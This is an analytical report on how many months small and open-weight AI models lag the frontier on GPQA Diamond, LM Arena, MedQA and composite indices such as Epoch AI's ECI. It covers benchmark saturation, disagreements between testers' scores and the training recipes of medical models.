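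DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on text generated by its larger model, R1, and released the two together, so a small model reached 60 percent at the same time as a large one. But the small model scored 62 percent, ten points below R1, and it took another six months for a model of that size to reach 70 percent.

Much smaller models soon passed 60 percent. LG's EXAONE-Deep-7.8B scored 62.6 percent in March 2025, and Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61.1 percent that August. If those scores are accurate, the size needed fell from 33 billion parameters to 4 billion in under seven months. However, they may be the developers' own figures, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reports a lower score, 58.6 percent, for Gemma 4 E4B, a 2026 model of about the same size as Hunyuan-4B, meant for phones and similar devices.

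Seventy percent is the most meaningful of these thresholds because it is close to an expert's score. OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored just under 70 percent, according to a Nature article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Their scores are free of the selection bias in the original checkers' scores. A model that averages 70 percent can still be below expert level in some subjects. By OpenAI's figures, o1 scored 93 percent in physics but only 65 percent in chemistry.

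According to Epoch AI, R1 scored 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, and o1 had reached 75 percent six weeks before R1 came out. These scores contradict a claim by the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) that R1 was ahead of every other model at its release, which would mean a lag of zero at the top of the scale.

### How much depends on single models

The 7.3-month lag at 70 percent depends on leaving out o1-preview, which OpenAI released twelve weeks before o1 and which is not in Epoch AI's table for the consumer-card study. In Epoch AI's separate runs, o1-preview scored 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports 73.3 percent. If o1-preview counts as the first model to reach 70 percent, the small models' lag grows from 7.3 to 10.1 months, and the lag for open-weight models of any size grows from 1.5 to 4.3 months. The 60 percent row stays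 the same because o1-mini came out on the same day as o1-preview.

A near miss by a small model affects the lag about as much. Microsoft's Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, with 15 billion parameters, scored 68.9 percent in April 2025. Three more correct answers would have taken it past 70 percent and cut the lag behind o1 to 4.8 months. The lag at this threshold can therefore range from 5 to 10 months, depending on one missing model and three questions.

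The 50 percent row is no more certain. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 49 percent, but OpenAI reported 50.6. If OpenAI's figure is right, the frontier reached 50 percent in May 2024, and the small models' lag becomes 6.5 months. The 1.1-month lag for open-weight models of any size depends on Llama 3.1-405B, which passed 50 percent by one point. Mistral Large 2 came out a day later and scored 49 percent in one set of Epoch AI's results and 51.3 in another, which Epoch AI published to check developers' claims. If Llama 3.1-405B and Mistral Large 2 were both really just below 50, the next open model to pass was QwQ-32B-Preview, and the lag was over five months.

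Another problem is that three of the small models in the table, with about 33 billion parameters each, came out before Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090 at the end of January 2025. Under the 28-billion limit for the RTX 4090, Microsoft's 15-billion-parameter Phi-4 would have been the first model in the data to pass both 40 and 50 percent, in December 2024. The lag would rise from 10.4 to 13.2 months at 40 percent, but only from 5.3 to 5.8 months at 50 percent.

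Such accidents affect Epoch AI's average of 7.4 months less than they affect any single row. Adding o1-preview would raise the frontier line in late 2024 and probably lengthen the average somewhat, while adding a strong small model that nobody tested would probably shorten it.

### Eighty percent and above

Two models from 2026 extend the series. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, released on 24 February 2026, scored 85.5 percent, according to ApX's *Qwen3.5-27B*. Google reports 84.3 percent for Gemma 4 31B. Both models fit on an RTX 5090 under Epoch AI's original assumptions, and Qwen3.5-27B barely fits on an RTX 4090.

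The independent scores are similar. Design for Online, a website that republishes results from Artificial Analysis, lists 85.7 percent for Gemma 4 31B and 84.2 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. Both models score well above 80 percent whichever tester's results are used.

Developers' scores on this exam are also generally fairly trustworthy. When Epoch AI ran eight leading models itself, none of its scores differed significantly from the published ones, which were about one point higher on average. But the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could only have detected exaggerations of roughly 4 to 6 points or more. It also covered large models rather than small ones.

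Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 84 percent on 25 March 2025, eleven months before Qwen3.5-27B. Eleven months is an upper limit on the lag, since another small model may have passed 80 percent in between, so it isn't evidence that small models have started to fall further behind. Open-weight models without a size limit were much quicker. DeepSeek reported 81.0 percent for R1-0528, its update of R1, about two months after Gemini 2.5 Pro.

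The 2026 models also weaken the objection about memory. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that turning off Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning mode cut its token use to a quarter and lowered its score on the firm's index by only 5 points, to 37. The model's 84.2 percent on GPQA Diamond appears next to an index score of 37.2, so it probably achieved that result without long reasoning. Shorter reasoning needs a much smaller cache.

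By early 2026, model size made little difference to scores on this exam. LMLearning, a Chinese comparison site, lists GLM-5 at 86.0 percent and Kimi K2.5 at 87.6 percent. Both are open-weight models far too large for a consumer graphics card, but they answered only about one to four more questions correctly than Qwen3.5-27B.

The dates are less certain for the 90 percent threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a score of 92.4 percent on 11 December 2025, according to the developer scores that AI Stats collects. LLM Stats listed the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 90.5 percent in June 2026. That suggests a lag of about half a year for open-weight models of any size. The lag would be longer if another closed model passed 90 percent before GPT-5.2, and shorter if Kimi K2.6 came out well before June. Neither Gemma 4 31B nor Qwen3.5-27B reached 90 percent. Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B have since replaced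 them as the leading small open models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, so a small model may already have reached 90 percent.

### Why the lag is longer on LM Arena

LM Arena rates models by users' votes, and Epoch AI used the ratings that correct for style, such as length and formatting. The average lag on LM Arena is 12.4 months, five months longer than on GPQA Diamond.

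Part of the difference is that the two measures reward different things. QwQ-32B-Preview, the first small model above 50 percent on GPQA Diamond, narrowly beat the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet there, by 56 percent to 54. On LM Arena it was 171 points behind, at 1169 against 1340. Under the usual formula for such ratings,

share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

Claude would win about 73 percent of direct comparisons with QwQ-32B-Preview. QwQ-32B-Preview was an early experiment in long reasoning, which helps with hard science questions but much less with the ordinary requests behind many of the votes. OpenAI saw a milder version of this in its tests, where people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

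Google's Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, scored only 43 percent on GPQA Diamond in March 2025, when other small models scored above 60, but its LM Arena rating of 1363 was higher than that of the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer can evidently catch up with frontier models on one of these measures but not the other.

The rest of the difference comes from averaging over a period in which the lag was shrinking by nearly seven months per year. First crossings show the same decline, unevenly:

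| LM Arena rating | Frontier | Small model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1275 | GPT-4, Jun 2023 | Gemma 2 27B, Jun 2024 | 12.4 |
| 1300 | GPT-4 Turbo, Nov 2023 | QwQ-32B, Mar 2025 | 16.0 |
| 1325 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | QwQ-32B, Mar 2025 | 9.8 |
| 1350 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Oct 2024 | Gemma 3 27B, Mar 2025 | 4.6 |
| 1375 | o1, Dec 2024 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, Jul 2025 | 7.8 |

By mid-2025, the lag of small models on LM Arena had fallen from a year to about 8 months, measured at the highest rating they had reached. That is close to their 7.3-month lag at 70 percent on GPQA Diamond.

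A long lag on LM Arena can also reflect a modest difference in quality, because frontier ratings rose by only about 80 points a year. At that rate, a lag of 12.4 months corresponds to 83 points. Under the formula, the frontier model would then get 62 percent of the votes and the small model more than a third.

### When the frontier nears 100 percent

By the autumn of 2026, GPQA Diamond scores barely distinguished the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3 percent. The same model at a higher reasoning setting scored 96.1, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line of models, scored 95.3, two questions behind first place. For scores this high, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.4 points, so the ranking could easily be different on another 198 questions of the same kind.

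Researchers call a test in this state saturated. Saturation affects each way of measuring the lag differently.

The score gap shrinks, as it did on MMLU, even if the lag stays the same. From June 2023 to July 2025, the best score in Epoch AI's data rose from 31 to 87 percent, or about 2.3 points a month. At that rate, a lag of 7.4 months meant a gap of about 17 points. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which came nine months later, the best score rose by only about 0.4 points a month, so the same lag would mean a gap of about 3 points.

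Straight trend lines stop working as scores approach 100 percent. The frontier's line, extended from July 2025, would have reached 100 percent in January 2026. A line that also included newer data would be too flat for the earlier years and too steep for the later ones, so its distance from the small models' line would be a poor measure of their lag. An S-shaped curve avoids scores above 100 percent, but near the top a small error in a score corresponds to a difference of many months.

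First crossings are a more durable measure, because a threshold such as 80 percent keeps its meaning after the frontier has passed it. But once the frontier has passed 95 percent, no further 5-point step can separate it from its followers, however much it improves. The last steps also depend on very few questions. Moving from 90 to 95 percent takes ten more correct answers, and some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

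A harder exam can separate models that score almost the same on a nearly saturated one. Google reports on its Hugging Face model card that two Gemma 4 models scored 84.3 and 82.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, a difference of four questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that is much harder for current models, the same two models scored 19.5 and 8.7 percent without tools.

MMLU-Pro is also saturated. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1 percent on it, and Artificial Analysis replaced three saturated tests in its index with harder ones, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business*. Two of the four measures in Epoch AI's 2025 study therefore can no longer show how far small models trail the current frontier.

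## Medical licensing questions

Small models took longer to catch up on medical exam questions than on graduate science questions. On MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, open-weight models of any size reached 60 percent about 9 months after frontier models did, and 86 percent at most 22 months after. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lagged the frontier by about 15 months at 60 percent and at most 36 months at 86 percent.

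Hospitals have reason to want small open-weight models because patient records generally cannot leave their control. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) argue in *From Small to Large* that doctors can therefore often use only models that run on the hospital's own machines.

### When the frontier passed 60 and 86 percent

Two groups reported scores above 60 percent in December 2022. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) tested Codex, a 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training on computer code. They put five solved questions with written-out reasoning in the prompt, had Codex answer every test question 100 times, and took the most frequent answer. Codex scored 60.2 percent, only two or three questions above 60 percent. Without examples or voting, it scored 52.9 percent. Google's Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters,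 reached 67.6 percent, also with voting, according to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*. The frontier was clearly past 60 percent by the end of 2022, even if Codex's narrow margin was due to chance.

OpenAI had released Codex earlier that year. Counting from its release would make the lags at 60 percent several months longer, but at that point nobody had shown that the model could reach that score.

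The frontier score then rose nearly 20 points in three months. Liévin and colleagues list GPT-4, from March 2023, at 86.1 percent and Google's Med-PaLM 2, from May, at 86.5 percent. The public could not use either model that produced these scores. In their paper on Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues attribute the 86.1 percent to a base version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions. They give 81.4 percent for the version OpenAI released. Google offered Med-PaLM 2 only to selected customers.

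As well as improving on MedQA, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by more than 30 points on official practice questions for the licensing exam, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023).

### When open-weight and small models followed

The small and open-weight models' scores come from several testers. Google tested DeepSeek R1 and its own medical models for the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). Nananukul and Kejriwal tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models in September 2026. The MedPsy scores come from *MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the technology company Tether about its own models.

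| Model | Date | Parameters (billions) | MedQA score | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT | December 2022 | 2.7 | 50.3% | one |
| Llama 2 70B | September 2023 | 70 | 62.5% | vote over 50 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 2024 | 8 | 59.0% | as reported by developer |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 2024 | 70 | 78.2% | as reported by developer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 | 67.5% | one |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 | 90.1% | one |
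| MedGemma 4B | May 2025 | 4 | 64.4% | one |
| MedGemma 27B | May 2025 | 27 | 87.7% | extra computation per answer |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 21 | 85.3% | one |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 | 90.6% | one |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | March 2026 | 9 | 91.9% | one |
| MedPsy-1.7B | 2026 | 1.7 | 75.1% | one (mean of three runs) |
| MedPsy-4B | 2026 | 4 | 84.4% | one (mean of three runs) |

PubMedGPT was the best small model when the frontier passed 60 percent, with a score of 50.3 percent. InstructGPT, which is related to Codex and more than 60 times the size of PubMedGPT, scored 46.0 percent when it answered each question once without seeing solved examples. PMC-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on medical papers and textbooks, reached about 56 percent in 2023.

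The lag in reaching 60 percent is easiest to measure between Codex and Llama 2 70B, because Liévin and colleagues tested both in nearly the same way. They reported the Llama 2 70B result nine months after the Codex result and two months after Meta released Llama 2. Meditron-70B, a version of Llama 2 with further medical training, reached about 70 percent in November 2023, also by taking a vote among its answers.

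Meerkat-7B was probably the first model under 10 billion parameters to pass. Its developers at Korea University reported a score above 60 percent at the end of March 2024 and described it as a first for a model of that size. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no special medical training, came out four months later. It is unclear whether JSL-MedLlama 3 8B, a medical model from 2024, passes, because its developer reported 61.4 percent but Vitabile and colleagues measured 56.4.

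| Level | Frontier | Open-weight, any size | Lag in months | Under 10 billion | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Codex, Dec 2022 | Llama 2 70B, Sep 2023 | 9 | Meerkat-7B, Mar 2024 | 15 |
| 86% | GPT-4 (base), Mar 2023 | DeepSeek R1, Jan 2025 | at most 22 | Qwen 3.5 9B, Mar 2026 | at most 36 |

The lags at 86 percent are upper limits. R1 scored 4 points above that level and Qwen 3.5 9B scored 6 above it, so weaker models may well have reached it earlier. One candidate is Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024. If it could score 86 percent, the lag for open-weight models was at most 16 months.

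MedGemma 27B, which fits on one consumer graphics card, took 26 months to match the frontier score, and did so only with extra computation at answer time. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google reports that the same model scored 85.3 percent in a single run, just short of the frontier score.

The lag depends even more on the starting date. GPT-4o, which became publicly available in May 2024, scored 86.5 percent in Google's tests. Measured from that release, the lag was 8 months for R1, 12 for MedGemma 27B and 22 for Qwen 3.5 9B. Much of the long lag at 86 percent therefore comes from counting from two early scores by models that the public could not use.

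Small models also had a shorter lag near the top of the scale. Qwen 3.5 9B answered about one fewer question correctly than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model that scored 92.0 percent and came out less than a year earlier. Another closed model, such as OpenAI's o1, may have reached 92 percent before Gemini did, which would make the lag at that level longer.

### The same model with different scores

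Different testers' scores for some of these models differ by more than the gap between the models. The table also includes the scores *Sage-Med* (2026) reports for Baichuan-M3, a large Chinese medical model.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 64.4% (Google) | 85.6% (Nananukul and Kejriwal) |
| MedGemma 27B | 83.3% (Vitabile and colleagues) | 92.0% (Nananukul and Kejriwal) |
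| Baichuan-M3-235B | 88.9% (Vitabile and colleagues) | 93.8% (*Sage-Med*) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.0% (Vitabile and colleagues) | 90.6% (Nananukul and Kejriwal) |

The 21-point difference for MedGemma 4B is much larger than the differences of up to 5 points that normally come from a change of prompt or settings. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran both MedGemma models through an outside service, which may have served a different or modified model. If their score were right, a 4-billion-parameter model would have come within a point of 86 percent in May 2025. Google's reported score of 64.4 percent is more credible, because Google would have had a strong reason to publish the higher score if the model had achieved it.

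Even ordinary disagreements between published scores affect the lag. Two of MedGemma 27B's four published scores are above 86 percent, and the other two are lower.

### How small models raised their scores

Voting helped the early models most. It works because a model's correct answers tend to agree while its mistakes scatter over the other options. Liévin and colleagues found that the share of votes for an answer was a fairly good estimate of its chance of being right. However, a vote over 100 answers takes about 100 times the computation of a single answer.

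The best small models of 2026 no longer need a vote among several answers, but some write a lot before answering. Nananukul and Kejriwal's token counts imply that Qwen 3.5 9B processed about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt, 3.5 times as many as the closed GPT-5.6 Luna.

PubMedGPT's developers trained it from scratch on biomedical papers, while the developers of PMC-LLaMA and Meditron started with general Llama models and continued their next-word training on medical text. Google added no further medical text to the general training for MedGemma, reasoning that the underlying model, Gemma 3, had already been trained on a large and varied body of text. Instead, Google used a much larger model to answer the training questions from seven medical question sets, including 9,275 from MedQA, and trained MedGemma to reproduce its answers. The larger model also generated about 200,000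 new questions, each based on five real examples. Google then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Vitabile and colleagues published the score after each step of a similar training process. They first trained two general Qwen3 models on about 10 million synthetic questions on biology, medicine and health, with reasoning written by Baichuan-M3, a model with 235 billion parameters. They then trained them on a smaller set of real exam questions, again with reasoning by Baichuan-M3. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed, and the second concentrated on questions that the model had got wrong in all five attempts.

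| Step | MedPsy-1.7B | MedPsy-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 starting model | 47.2% | 70.9% |
| Reasoning on synthetic questions | 64.0% | 82.4% |
| Reasoning on exam questions | 68.8% | 84.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, easier questions | 68.2% | 84.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, harder questions | 75.1% | 84.4% |

The larger model made nearly all of its progress in the first two steps and ended 4.5 points below its teacher, while the smaller one gained another 7 points from the last round. Generating the teacher's answers took about 8,000 of the 8,250 GPU hours in the final run, so the recipe takes little compute only if a strong open-weight teacher exists and its answers have already been generated.

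Both MedPsy models, like MedGemma, were trained on MedQA's 9,176 training questions. This is legitimate, but their scores therefore partly measure preparation for this exam. Vitabile and colleagues also chose the teacher and the starting models by their results on the same tests used for the final scores. Removing 157 test questions that overlapped with training data, about 1 percent of the total across seven exams, did not change the ranking.

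MedPsy-4B is small enough for a phone. Compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 2.6 gigabytes, and the compression lowers its exam scores by less than a point. Its answers average about 900 tokens, compared with 2,950 for the Qwen3 model it came from. On a laptop, the median answer took under 9 seconds.

*MedLLM* (2026) describes a medical model with 0.1 billion parameters that was competitive with 7-billion-parameter models when the question came with a passage containing the needed facts, but not when the model had to recall them. MedQA supplies no such passage, which may be one reason very small models took longer to catch up on it.

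### Medical training and newer general models

Medical training raises a model's score substantially. MedGemma 4B scored 13.7 points higher than the general Gemma 3 4B, and MedGemma 27B scored 12.8 points higher than Gemma 3 27B, or 10.4 without the extra computation per answer. MedPsy-4B gained 13.5 points over its Qwen3 starting model, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained 27.9.

A newer or better general model can quickly cancel the advantage from medical training. In Google's own tests, the general Qwen3 VL 4B scored 76.8 percent, ahead of MedGemma 4B and its 2026 successor, MedGemma 1.5 4B, which scored 69.1 percent. Qwen3 VL 4B also scored 26 points higher than Gemma 3 4B, another general model, which is about twice the gain that medical training gave Gemma.

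General and medical models are more evenly matched when tested across languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested 56 models on MedQA in twelve languages. The general Qwen3-8B and the medical Bio-Medical-LLaMA-3-8B each scored higher in six. The medical model's highest score in any language was 77.5 percent, compared with 72.0 for the general model. OpenBioLLM-8B scored below 30 percent in every language, roughly the level of guessing, although its developer had reported 59.0 percent on the English questions. A drop this large usually means that the model failed to answer in the required format.

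Specialisation therefore shortens the lag modestly. Meerkat-7B passed 60 percent four months before Llama 3.1 8B. MedGemma 27B passed 86 percent about nine months before Qwen 3.5 35B, a general model of similar size from February 2026, though other general models may have passed that score in between.

### Harder questions and the real exam

The USMLE has three steps, which candidates take at different stages of training and must pass individually. MedQA mixes questions from all three, so a model can average 60 percent on it while failing a step.

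MedQA has also become too easy to separate the leading models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison, all twelve models scored above 60 percent, and only 12 of the 1,273 questions were missed by all of them. The gap between larger and smaller models is wider on harder sets. On MedBullets, a collection of 303 board-preparation cases posted online since April 2022, the larger models scored an average of 7.7 points lower than on MedQA, and the smaller models 12.3 points lower. Qwen 3.5 9B trailed GPT-5.6 Luna by 3 points on MedQA and by 12 on MedBullets.

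The difference is even greater on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. MedPsy-4B trails Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 11 points on MedQA but by 48 on MedXpertQA, where it scores 30.6 percent. That is below the 36.2 percent that Google had reported for Gemini 2.5 Flash more than a year earlier. Google kept MedXpertQA out of MedGemma's training, and MedGemma 27B scored 25.7 percent on it, while OpenAI's o3 scored 54.6 percent. The same two models were less than 6 points apart on MedQA.

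### Changing the answer choices

Models can also score well by recognising the right option without being able to produce it. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) tested this by replacing the correct option in MedQA questions with "none of the other answers", which then became correct. A clinician confirmed that 68 of the altered questions still had a valid answer. Accuracy fell by about 9 points for DeepSeek R1, 16 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 38 for Llama 3.3 70B.

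Open-weight models had both the smallest and the largest of these drops, so the drops don't distinguish open models from closed ones. R1 and o3-mini, the two that reason at length before answering, dropped least. The other models may also have learned from thousands of exam questions that one of the listed diagnoses is nearly always right. That assumption helps on exams, but it would be dangerous with a patient whose illness is not on the list.

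Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices, so the models had to write their own answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded these against the key. Average accuracy on three exams fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. An independent expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 50 of the grades and agreed with 49, so faulty grading probably explains little of the drop.

Lucky guesses account for about 6 of the 31 lost points. By the guessing formula given earlier for MMLU, a model that scores 82.3 percent on four-option questions answers about 76 percent of them without guessing.

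Some questions also stop making sense without their options. One MedQA question describes a boy with leukaemia and asks which of the following factors most strongly indicates a poor prognosis. The correct answer is his chromosomal abnormality, but without the list a model could name another valid factor and be marked wrong.

The models also seem to have reasoned less. Nananukul and Kejriwal's records show Qwen 3.5 9B going from about 5,700 tokens per question to about 530, although they write that only the choices changed. MedGemma 27B used under 180, including the question, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. Their suggestion that medically trained models depend more on the choices rests on large drops for the two MedGemma models, so the apparent reduction in reasoning undermines it. Doubts about the service that ran those models weaken it further.

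For the lag, the more important result is that the gap between each provider's smaller and larger model grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points once the choices were gone. It grew for all six providers. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to the frontier than they are. Guessing alone could produce an effect of this size, since with four options it shrinks every gap in knowledge by a quarter:

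13.4 × 0.75 ≈ 10.1

The gap in what models know may therefore be about a third larger than the gap in their exam scores. But this doesn't necessarily change the lag in months, because guessing raises the scores of older frontier models as much as those of today's small models.

Memorised questions seem to matter less. The best models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions when shown only the four answer options. They were more accurate on those questions, but the twelve models still averaged 81.0 percent on the questions they could not reconstruct.

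### Conversations with patients

OpenAI's HealthBench is closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice exam, since doctors rarely receive a complete case with four possible answers. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians. A grading model checks each reply against the criteria for that conversation. Vitabile and colleagues ran the benchmark with three different grading models. MedPsy-4B scored 74, 66 and 51, and MedGemma 27B scored 65, 59 and 45. Each model's score varied by roughly 20 points depending on the grader, but MedPsy-4B scored higher with all three.

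Small models can evidently do well on questions that aren't multiple choice, but HealthBench scores seem to depend on something other than medical knowledge. MedPsy-1.7B beat MedGemma 27B on HealthBench under all three graders, although it scored 8 points lower on MedQA in the same paper. Vitabile and colleagues also trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same questions with answers from different teachers. The copies' exam averages differed by less than half a point, while their HealthBench scores ranged from 59.5 to 71. A small model can apparently learn from its teacher what a thorough and careful reply looks like without learning more medicine.

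Interactive tests are harder for the smallest models. In AgentClinic, a model plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders tests and reaches a diagnosis. Google found that MedGemma 27B outperformed human physicians on the cases drawn from MedQA, while the 4-billion-parameter version had trouble following the instructions.

Real users add further difficulties. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

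The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the descriptions directly, but participants who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. These participants did no better than the control group at naming conditions or deciding what to do. Users often left out important details and did not always act on the correct suggestions they received.

A small model that scores about 86 percent on MedQA has matched GPT-4o's score, but GPT-4o did not measurably help the public in this trial. The three models tested date from 2024, however, and a newer model might ask for the missing details itself. The participants were also acting out a written case, and someone with real symptoms may describe them differently.

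## Composite indices of open-weight and closed models

On single exams, open-weight models took from one month (50 percent on GPQA Diamond) up to 22 months (86 percent on MedQA) to match the frontier. A composite index combines many tests into one score per model, so the lag depends less on any one exam. The best-documented index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by Epoch AI. Epoch AI has published three main estimates of the open-weight lag: about a year in November 2024 (before the ECI existed), three months in October 2025, and four months in May 2026. Most of the drop between the first two comes from a change of method, and six to seven months fits the 2026 ECI data better than four.

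### How the ECI puts many tests on one scale

A plain average of test scores would not work over several years. Frontier models score near 100 percent on the old tests, older models score near zero on the new ones, and few models have taken the same set. The ECI instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

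expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases past that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. By the formula, a model 8 points above that difficulty should score 84 percent on ARC-AGI but only 65 percent on WeirdML.

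The index uses scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Two models that never took the same test are still on the same scale as long as other models link their tests. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind.

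The index's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. At that rate, a model with an 8-point lead could handle tasks about three times as long.

Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, one point equals a little less than a month of frontier progress.

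A model's score can change even if the model doesn't, because each new batch of results requires refitting the whole index. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 139.6 points in October 2025 and 142.0 in September 2026. That 2.4-point difference corresponds to two months of lag. A single number is also a poor measure of specialised models, which can be excellent in their field and still have a low ECI.

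### From a year to three months

In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. The lag ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the benchmark. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the best-known example, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

The October 2025 analysis used the ECI and covered January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI plotted the best score to date for all models and for open-weight models, then averaged the time lag between the two lines over the range of scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, although the figure in the headline was three.

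Llama 3.1-405B illustrates how much the method matters. It has 129.0 points in the scores from September 2026, and its lag depends on which closed model it is compared with:

| Closed model | Release | ECI | Lag of Llama 3.1-405B in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.1, if a statistical tie counts |

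All four lags are correct, but they measure slightly different things. They differ so much because the frontier gained only 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so raising the threshold from 126 to 126.5 points cuts the lag from 16 months to less than 5. The index can't reliably separate those two levels, since the 90 percent range for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

Applying the ECI to the date of the first report shows how much the method affects the estimate. In early November 2024, the best open-weight model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with 129.1 points. The frontier had passed that level in June, so the ECI would have given a lag of about 4.5 months when Epoch AI reported a year. The same calculation for the end of October 2025 gives 6.5 months, because the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, was still below the level that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April.

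On this measure, the lag grew between the two reports. Much of open models' progress in catching up came earlier and all at once. Before Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, no open-weight model had matched GPT-4, which was then 16 months old.

### Four months or six

For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI switched to its day-by-day catch-up rule and averaged the lags for every day from 1 January to 28 May. It used the bootstrap to decide whether a past record holder was significantly better than the best open-weight model. Epoch AI drew random samples from its benchmark results, with some results repeated and others left out, and refitted the index on each sample. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the old record holder in at least 5 percent of the refits.

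This rule is generous, since an open model can rank lower in 94 of 100 refits and still count as level. It also shortens the estimated lag when the data are noisier, because noise makes a real difference harder to detect. The estimate is four months because of this leniency, while a strict comparison gives six.

The score gap supports the longer figure. Over the same period the best open-weight model trailed by an average of 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the frontier's speed at about 15 points a year instead of 14. The two rates give:

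8 points ÷ 15 points a year ≈ 6.4 months

8 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 6.9 months

The strict version of the day-by-day calculation gives a lag of 6.7 months with the September 2026 scores. The average gap is also wider with these newer scores, at about 9 points, which would mean a lag of nearly 8 months at 14 points a year.

The October 2025 estimate of 3.5 months has the same problem. Its average gap was 7 points, and the frontier gained about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 Pro, so the gap corresponds to roughly nine months. This conversion is crude because the frontier's rate of progress changed so much during the period, but it also suggests that the estimate is too low.

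Epoch AI described the lag in 2026 as slightly longer than the one it had found in October. The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the two estimates used different rules and the first estimate's confidence interval includes four months.

The dates when models first crossed each ECI threshold give a more consistent history. The table uses the September 2026 scores and counts an open-weight model only if it reaches the threshold outright.

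| ECI | Frontier | Open-weight | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jun 2024 | Phi-4, Dec 2024 | 5.7 |
| 135 | o1-mini, Sep 2024 | DeepSeek R1, Jan 2025 | 4.3 |
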